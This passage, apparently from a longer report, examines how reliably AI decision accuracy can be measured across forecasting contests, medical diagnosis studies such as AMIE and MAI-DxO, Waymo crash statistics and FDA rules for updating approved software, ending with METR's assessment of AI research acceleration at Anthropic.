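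The weak point of both methods is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose each of the five deciders is still wrong 10% of the time, but all five are wrong together on 2% of cases. The majority's error rate is then about 2.5% instead of 0.9%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 2%. If the checker shares some of the agent's misunderstandings and catches only half of its errors, the agent completes 60% of the 100-step jobs instead of 90%.

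Shared errors are common even among people who work separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because different programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

Copies of a single language model share all their weights, so their errors are even less likely to be independent. As with the loan forms, voting can remove only failures that come and go between runs, so an agent with high outcome consistency gains little from it. Using models from different companies should help, but those models learn from much of the same text. In Go, the ring trick also worked against programs other than KataGo.

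A check that works differently from the agent is less likely to repeat its mistakes. An airline could, for example, add a few lines of ordinary code that block any refund larger than the customer's payment. The code would catch some of the most common violations on τ-bench, however persuasive the customer had been, but it could not determine whether the customer was entitled to a refund.

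## Forecasting world events

Later events can also check a system's forecasts, and they don't share its misunderstandings. If a model gives a government a 30% chance of falling by March, that forecast has no effect on whether the government falls. Forecasting is the cleanest test of decision accuracy outside games, because the questions can be about almost anything, nobody knows the answers at the time, and the forecasts can be scored against what happens. An election takes place whatever anyone predicted, so forecasters always learn the result, while banks and bail courts can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid or the defendants they detained would have returned to court.

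### Learning from what happened

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained two small language models on the models' own forecasts. They took 12,100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Sam Altman would attend the presidential inauguration, from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The researchers knew all the outcomes, but the models' original training had ended before the events took place.

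For each training question, the model read a summary of earlier news, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. It then tried again until it gave a different probability, and the researchers dropped the question if it never did. They ranked the two attempts by how close each came to what happened, so if the event did not happen, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. They then trained the model to be more likely to reason as it had in the better attempt, without ever showing it a human forecast.

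The 2,300 test questions all resolved after the last of the training questions. The table gives the models' Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model (14 billion weights) | Before training | Trained on random rankings | Trained on real rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.196, not significantly better than either trained model. The models trained on random rankings had received the same news, so most of the improvement must have come from the outcomes.

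However, the ranking is flawed because it records only which forecast was closer to the outcome, not whether that forecast was too bold. If an event has a 70% chance and the model's two attempts give 60% and 90%, the 90% forecast will rank first 70% of the time, although its expected Brier score is worse (0.25 compared with 0.22). Training on many such pairs should push a model towards extreme forecasts, and the results are consistent with this. After training, the DeepSeek model had very good scores (below 0.05) on 33% of questions, up from 23%, but it also had very bad scores (above 0.5) on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. Its average score improved, but someone who loses most from confident mistakes might prefer the untrained model.

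The researchers did not have the improved models make new forecasts for a second round of training, whereas AlphaGo Zero repeated its cycle of play and training many times.

### Rewarding the score itself

Turtel's group later switched to reinforcement learning, which can reward each forecast by its Brier score instead of comparing pairs. This removes the bias towards extremes, since the expected score is best when the forecast matches the true probability. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the group trained a model on about 100,000 questions and combined seven of its forecasts for each test question. The combined forecasts scored 0.190 on 1,265 Polymarket questions, compared with about 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for o1, a leading OpenAI model at the time. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, so the method closed about two-fifths of the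 gap between the untrained model and the market.

Even a fair scoring rule partly rewards luck. If an event with a 5% chance of happening does happen, a forecast of 40% earns a higher reward than a forecast of 5%, however bad the reasoning behind it. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that this may teach a model to justify whatever happened rather than weigh the evidence available beforehand. Luck averages out over enough questions, but world events produce results much more slowly than games do, and more computing power can't speed them up.

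Newer systems also learn how to look for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes agents that forecast future events and train on the outcomes once they are known. The training rewards their search queries as well as their final probabilities. The agents' forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight consecutive days of training. *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026) uses past Polymarket questions to train a forecaster to search. It includes only questions on which the market price was between 10% and 90% at the time of the forecast, because a model could score well on nearly settled questions without skill. Its test set has 265 questions. If scores vary as much as they did in Turtel's first experiment, an average over 265 questions has a typical error of about 0.013, nearly as large as the gains in that experiment. Comparing two models on the same questions removes only some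 of this error.

Training on outcomes has so far mostly helped small models catch up. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, concludes that it can bring openly available models close to the previous generation of commercial models, but not to the best ones available at the same time. The systems that now rival top human forecasters are mostly commercial language models in scaffolds that people designed. Developers use outcomes to improve these systems, by rerunning them on past questions and keeping the changes that help, but the improvement comes more from people than from the systems themselves.

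### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. About half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. A program generates the rest from databases of prices, economic statistics and similar data. The institute compares the systems' forecasts with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

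AI systems overtook the public at forecasting while still trailing superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. At that point, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system also ranked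 above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it, since a test with too few questions will also miss a real difference. The human predictions are also old. The institute last collected them from superforecasters in 2024, and it compares scores on different questions using a statistical adjustment that it says becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human standard stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is fair, especially since people now have better AI to help them. In an experiment with 991 people, cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, an assistant built on the much older GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.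 The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and bots forecast the same new questions in the same season. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest between ten professional forecasters, whom the platform picks for their records, and the ten best bots. The organisers chose the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the contest questions would not affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

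On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/p),

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 66%, the bots score −9.5. The table shows the averages for each season, including the latest, which Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
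|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots gave what happened a probability roughly 18% lower than the professionals did, and −0.26 means a probability less than 0.3% lower. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to be luck, but the change from spring to summer could easily be luck. The summer result is also less precise than the spring one, so either the bots or the professionals could really have been several points ahead in summer.

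In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. Metaculus also found the bots ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, though the samples were small. In summer, professionals had the four highest individual scores and took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Only the best bots are close to the professionals; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

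### The AI that won the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest for people and bots, for the first time. Its builder, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

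The article doesn't give the number of questions or the winning margin. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring contest, a team that was truly 1.25 points per question better than its opponent would still lose a 50-question contest about three times in ten. Luck affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants even more. Three bots in the top five are better evidence than one in first place, though bots that rely on the same few language models will tend to do well or badly together.

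The Cup also gave the most points to entrants whose forecasts were most accurate for the longest time, which favours a bot that can update at any hour. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Some developers offer their winnings as evidence of forecasting skill. A founder of Preseen, a forecasting start-up, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. At fair prices, no betting strategy has a better than 1-in-54,000 chance of doing that by luck. But millions of people use these markets, and if enough of them kept staking everything they had, a few could make such fortunes without any skill. It is less likely that one of those few would also be building a forecasting system, so the result is still some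 evidence of skill.

### How a forecasting test can mislead

Many claims that AI matches superforecasters come from backtests, in which researchers ask a model about past events and try to hide the outcomes from it. The model may have learned the answer in training, or its search may return a misdated article that reveals it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that telling models to ignore what they know does not work. It also describes a system that beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 against the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). An informal attempt to reproduce the result on other questions failed.

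A little leakage can distort a result. If a model that would otherwise score 0.20 finds the answer to one question in ten, its score drops to 0.18, an improvement about as large as Turtel's best. In Turtel's experiment, the untrained models received the same news, so leaked answers alone can't explain why the trained ones did better. But if some articles revealed the outcome, training on real rankings, unlike training on random ones, would have taught the models to rely on those articles.

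Questions about the future solve this problem, but a forecaster may still be able to copy the market. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price for each market question. In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the site had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Of those with enough resolved questions to compare, 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but a program that repeated the price would have done about as well as either. Their tie on market questions may therefore show mainly that both stayed close to the market.

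Scores also depend on the mix of questions. The institute says language models may have an advantage on questions from databases, which reward looking up many figures and working out how often something usually happens. On Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring contest resolved No, so someone who answered 33% every time would have scored 0.22 without reading any news. Turtel and colleagues compared their models with the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, a score that is easy to beat if most of the events didn't happen.

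A contest can also provide much less evidence than its number of questions suggests if many of them are related. Ten questions about oil prices, shipping and elections might all depend on whether one war ends. If a contest has ten such groups of ten, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, its 100 questions measure the gap between the forecasters only as precisely as 18 unrelated questions would. Metaculus adjusted the weights of some related questions in the bots' own tournament for this reason.

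### A probability is not a decision

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether a new philanthropic project would halve the rate of colds by 2040. After five minutes, it estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by then. Even if that estimate is exactly right, a donor deciding whether to give also needs to know how much her money would change the probability. If the chance would be 6.9% without her money, she should probably spend it elsewhere, but if it would be 2%, she may have found an excellent cause.

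Her question is conditional because it is about what will happen if she does something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and the institute was preparing a new test.

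Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the donor's question. A recession is more likely if a central bank makes an emergency cut in interest rates, but mostly because banks make such cuts when they see trouble coming. The bank wants to know what the cut itself would do. Researchers can't fully check forecasts of that effect against events, because only one of the options ever happens. Forecasts used to guide decisions therefore have a problem of missing evidence that ordinary forecasts avoid.

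Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. AI could help a great deal with this because it can answer hundreds of follow-up questions for less than a panel of experts would charge for one. Someone still has to choose the questions, though Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told The Straits Times that the most advanced systems now write their own. Checking the answers to such questions against events can measure their accuracy without showing whether the questions were worth asking.

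### What a convincing record would look like

To show that AI matches the best forecasters, researchers would first have to decide how small a gap counts as a match. Judging by the spread of scores in the spring contest, they would need about 1,300 unrelated questions to measure the gap to within one point on the Metaculus scale. The bots and the professionals had 99 questions in common in that contest, so it would take about 13 contests like it. Four or five would be enough if the professionals answered all of the roughly 300 questions the bots did. The summer scores seem to have varied more, which would raise these numbers.

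Bots and professional forecasters should answer at the same time and with the same access to market prices, and researchers should report whether either group improves on those prices. The professionals should be free to use AI, as they would at work. The bots should stay the same throughout, or researchers should at least score each version separately. Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season, and a record that mixes versions is evidence about the developers as much as about any one bot.

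Reliability depends on a forecaster's worst forecasts as well as its average. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because it confused its units, and warns that one very confident mistake can cancel a season of gains. Researchers should publish the largest errors of both AI and human forecasters, and the contests should span enough years to include a few events that surprised nearly everyone.

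Forecasts over several years will be the hardest to test. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and a forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still do better over longer periods, though nobody has tested this rigorously. Developers will probably have replaced a model several times before its five-year forecasts resolve.

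## Diagnosis and driving

In diagnosis and driving, a single very confident mistake can kill someone, whereas in forecasting it lowers a score. AI systems now do better than people on average in some comparisons in both fields. Showing that their worst errors are rare enough is harder, especially if the system keeps changing.

### How AMIE practised consultations

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a language-model system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) describes how Google trained it. The researchers started with medical exam questions, clinicians' summaries and transcripts of nearly 99,000 real visits. The transcripts left out many conditions and were full of slang and interruptions, so the researchers also had AMIE generate its own consultations.

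Each simulated conversation starts with a disease. The system searches the web for passages about the disease's symptoms, treatment and typical patients, and uses them to invent a patient. One copy of AMIE plays the patient, another plays the doctor, and a third decides when the conversation is over. A fourth copy, which knows the correct diagnosis, comments on the doctor's performance. The doctor uses the comments to interview the same patient again from the beginning, then gets new comments and does one more interview. Each round of training used 11,686 conversations covering 5,230 conditions, and the newly trained AMIE could then play all four parts in the next round.

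*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists the critic's criteria. The doctor should be empathetic, avoid repetitive questions, and ask enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses before narrowing them down to the right one.

The cycle resembles AlphaGo Zero's, but the check is weaker. Each invented patient has a known disease, and the researchers discarded conversations in which AMIE failed to diagnose it. But a model wrote the symptoms from web pages. If those pages describe a heart attack mainly as crushing chest pain, AMIE will get little practice with patients who only feel sick and tired. The only check on empathy was the critic's opinion. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that a consultation is harder to score than a game of Go, and that the critic's ability to give useful feedback limited the improvement. They found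 that the simulated conversations were better after the critic's comments, but a model did the rating, and it rated conversation quality, not diagnostic accuracy.

### AMIE and primary-care doctors

The researchers then compared AMIE with 20 primary-care doctors, using actors trained to play patients in 159 scenarios. Each actor had two text conversations about the same scenario, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Three specialists rated each consultation, also without knowing whether it was with AMIE or a doctor.

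AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first suggestion or the whole list. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. Its diagnoses were about as good when it read the doctors' conversations as when it read its own. It was therefore no better than the doctors at getting information from patients, but it was better at interpreting it.

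The doctors were not used to diagnosing patients by live text chat, and they could not examine them or hear worry in their voices. AMIE also wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more caring. Only ten scenarios involved a patient with no new worrying condition, although most primary care work is ruling disease out.

### Hard cases and restricted doctors

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft study by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), found a larger gap between AI and doctors. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which the doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and test results, inventing plausible results for tests the real patient never had.

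Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a scaffold that has one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, and the other three argue against the leading diagnosis, control costs and check for mistakes. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly at an average testing cost of $2,397. A more expensive version reached 85.5%. The 21 doctors, who had a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20% at a cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%.

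Unlike doctors in practice, these doctors could not use search engines, online textbooks or language models, because the published cases would have been easy to find. They were all generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The study shows that the system can draw on far more knowledge of rare diseases than a generalist can recall unaided, but not that it would outperform the doctors who treat those diseases.

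It also leaves out healthy patients, so nobody could count false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease, and a system detects four of the five but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 50 of its 54 alarms will be false. Each false alarm may lead to a scan or biopsy that carries its own risks.

MAI-DxO is also weak evidence for self-improvement. People designed the scaffold, and it mostly lowered the cost of diagnosis. Without it, o3 was already right 78.6% of the time, at $7,850 a case.

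### AMIE with real patients

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston later tried AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every conversation and could stop any that seemed likely to cause harm, but never had to.

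Eight weeks later, a panel worked out the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and at the top in 56%. Physicians who did not know who had produced each list found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors'. They rated the two sets of treatment plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

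AMIE had clearly outperformed doctors when the patients were actors, but it did not do so with real patients. The doctors could now see and examine their patients. They had also received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their results were not independent of AMIE's. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If a doctor read "probably a viral infection" on AMIE's list, agreed, and the patient recovered, AMIE's diagnosis would count as correct even if the illness had another cause. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the cases without a confirming test, but it was still high in the cases with one.

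This AMIE was also a different system from the one that had practised on simulated patients. Google built it on a newer general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions written for the clinic and no additional medical training. The Boston results are therefore evidence about a strong general model in a human-designed scaffold, not about learning from self-generated consultations.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

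The Boston study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. A larger trial in Kenya had one. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult, which checks the patient's electronic record as the clinician fills it in and warns of possible mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days.

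Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all. Almost all the patients in both groups recovered, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions.

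The AI improved clinicians' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study that OpenAI and Penda ran together across nearly 40,000 visits, also found fewer errors with the tool. But in both studies, reviewers judged the care partly from notes that the AI had helped to improve, so a clinician who treated a patient the same way as before but explained it better would seem to have made fewer mistakes.

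Good advice also helps only if clinicians follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was not clinically justified in nearly three-quarters of the cases.

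### Where patients lose the model's accuracy

People who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to help them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about a sick person. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they liked, usually a search engine.

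When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at deciding what to do.

The researchers read the conversations to find out why accuracy had dropped. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations. They often missed it because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information. Users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final answers were hardly more accurate than these suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told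 to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with language models simulating patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. This is a problem for any system that, like AMIE, learns from simulated patients, because it practices on patients who explain themselves unusually well.

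The models in this study, including GPT-4o, were old by the time the results appeared, and the participants were not really ill. A system that asks its own questions, as AMIE does, should lose less information at the start, but its final accuracy still depends on whether the patient understands the answer and acts on it.

### Waymo and the human driver

Results from driverless cars are easier to interpret because no person has to accept the system's advice. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, compares the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers.

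The study compared Waymo with human drivers across 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%). Waymo also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists or motorcyclists. It was not significantly worse than human drivers in any type of crash.

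Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators, so counting them is easier than estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had. The researchers took human crashes from police reports and matched them to Waymo's vehicle type, kinds of road and locations. Location matters a great deal. On its safety page, Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. An average Phoenix driver would therefore seem 74% safer than average if compared with San Francisco drivers.

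Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* points out that human drivers don't report every crash. Unless researchers correct for this, people look safer than they are. Crashes that deploy airbags are harder to hide, so they make a better comparison than minor bumps. Insurance claims provide another check. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared only with people driving new cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better cars explain little of the gap.

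The average human driver is the right standard for a city deciding whether to allow self-driving taxis, because average drivers are who a taxi fleet would replace. That average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

Waymo's lead over human drivers has lasted as its mileage has grown. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles to the end of March. It had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance. By chance, a count of three could come from an underlying average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the true reduction between about 82% and 99% if the human figure is exact. These newer figures have not been peer reviewed, but errors in the human benchmark would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

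### The same mistake in every car

Average crash rates can hide mistakes that keep happening in unusual situations. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers that a person would normally notice. Regulators had learned of 16 such collisions over about two years, none of which injured anyone.

In December 2025 Waymo issued another recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, and said five of them happened after Waymo updated its software to solve the problem. Federal accident investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

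A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash statistics, so Waymo's crash record could keep improving while this error continued. People illegally pass school buses too, and we can't say that Waymo was worse without knowing how many buses each group encountered. But every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, and a software update reaches all of them at once, whether or not it fixes the mistake.

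### How many miles prove safety?

Deaths are so rare that a car can drive a very long way without showing that it is safer than people. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record is the one that gives such a record a 5% chance:

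(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It also applies to medicine. The physicians in Boston did not have to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as 3%. In a clinic with 40,000 patients, that might mean 1,200 dangerous conversations.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would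 reduce the requirement to about 224 million miles.

A system that is safer than human drivers will often fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A system with half their death rate would average 1.5, and would have only a 22% chance of having none.

Waymo's mileage is now close to these totals, but at least two people died in crashes involving its cars in 2025. In both cases another vehicle had hit the Waymo. If crashes are counted regardless of fault, as in Waymo's own comparisons, the upper limit for two deaths is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n. Over 220 million miles, that limit is 2.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the national human rate, though the comparison is rough because the national rate also covers highways and rural roads. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries is strong,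 but there is still too little data on deaths to prove much by itself. Fewer serious crashes should mean fewer deaths, so there is good reason to expect Waymo to be safer on this measure too.

### What an update does to the record

All this arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo's 220 million miles come from many versions of its software, and the current version drove only some of them. The Boston study had the same problem on a smaller scale. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, because patients were waiting too long for replies. They expected little loss of quality. But if the two models count as separate systems, each had a perfect record over only 50 conversations, and the upper limit on each one's failure rate is 6%, not 3%.

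Waymo drove about 15 million miles a month in early 2026 in the four areas it had served longest. At that rate, a month without a death would show only that a software version's death rate was below 20 per 100 million miles, a limit about 18 times the rate in the RAND calculation. The version would have to stay unchanged for about 18 months to reach 275 million miles.

Throwing away the whole record after every update would be too strict, since a new version usually resembles the old one. Suppose engineers decide that each monthly update reduces the value of the earlier miles by 20%. The record adds up to 15 + 12 + 9.6 + … million miles, which never exceeds 75 million, however long the cars drive. For the total to reach 275 million, each update would have to reduce the value of the earlier miles by less than about 5.5%. Nobody can measure the right reduction directly. It should be small for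 a corrected map and large for a retrained neural network, because retraining can change behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change.

Frequent changes may make a self-improving system safer, but they also leave less evidence that each version is safe. Edits that improve a coding agent on some tasks often make it fail at others, and in driving or medicine such failures may be too rare to show up before the next edit.

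More common errors are easier to track. Judging by the human rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, people would have about 27 airbag crashes in 15 million miles, which is a month of driving for Waymo. Waymo's cars would have about five if they kept their 82% advantage. A month is therefore enough to show that a new version still has far fewer of these crashes than people do. Engineers can also compare old and new versions in the same recorded situations, which takes far fewer miles than waiting for crashes. But a recording can't show how another driver would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, so the engineers have to simulate the reaction. They also can only test situations they have thought to include.

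### Approving changes in advance

American carmakers don't need federal approval before they update a car's software. Regulators usually step in afterwards, as they did with the school buses. But a significant change to an approved medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that retrained its software every month would normally have to apply again each time the retraining changed the device significantly.

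The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The plan must describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

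Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if each new version finds every collapsed lung in a fresh set of 300 images. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that a version that passes has a miss rate below about 1%. If the new version misses one, the hospital keeps the old version. The company can't use the plan to start detecting tumours, because that would be a different use of the device.

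This gives each version some evidence of its own, so it doesn't rely on its predecessor's. But a test of 300 images can't rule out an error that happens once in 5,000 images, so hospitals still need to watch for mistakes after each update. A pass is also weaker evidence if the company tried many versions before one passed, as with the coding agents.

The plan works best when people know in advance how the system will change, as when they retrain the same model on more X-rays. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine finds its own faults and decides how to rewrite its code, so its makers could not describe the changes in advance. They would have to limit it to changes they could describe, apply to the FDA again whenever it found a different change, or persuade the FDA to approve a test that any change must pass. The last option would allow the most self-improvement, but patients' safety would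 depend on how well the test covered cases nobody had foreseen.

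## Whether skill at specified tasks becomes general judgement

General judgement is the ability to decide well when the goal, the relevant facts and the standard of success are not given in advance. A driverless taxi, by contrast, is told where to go, and a forecasting bot usually answers questions that someone else has written. AI research is a good test of whether machines have general judgement, because researchers constantly have to choose which questions to pursue and when to give up on them. If AI systems can make those choices well, they could direct the development of their successors. Otherwise, people will still have to make the choices, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

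### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They had access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

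The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to the extracts in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

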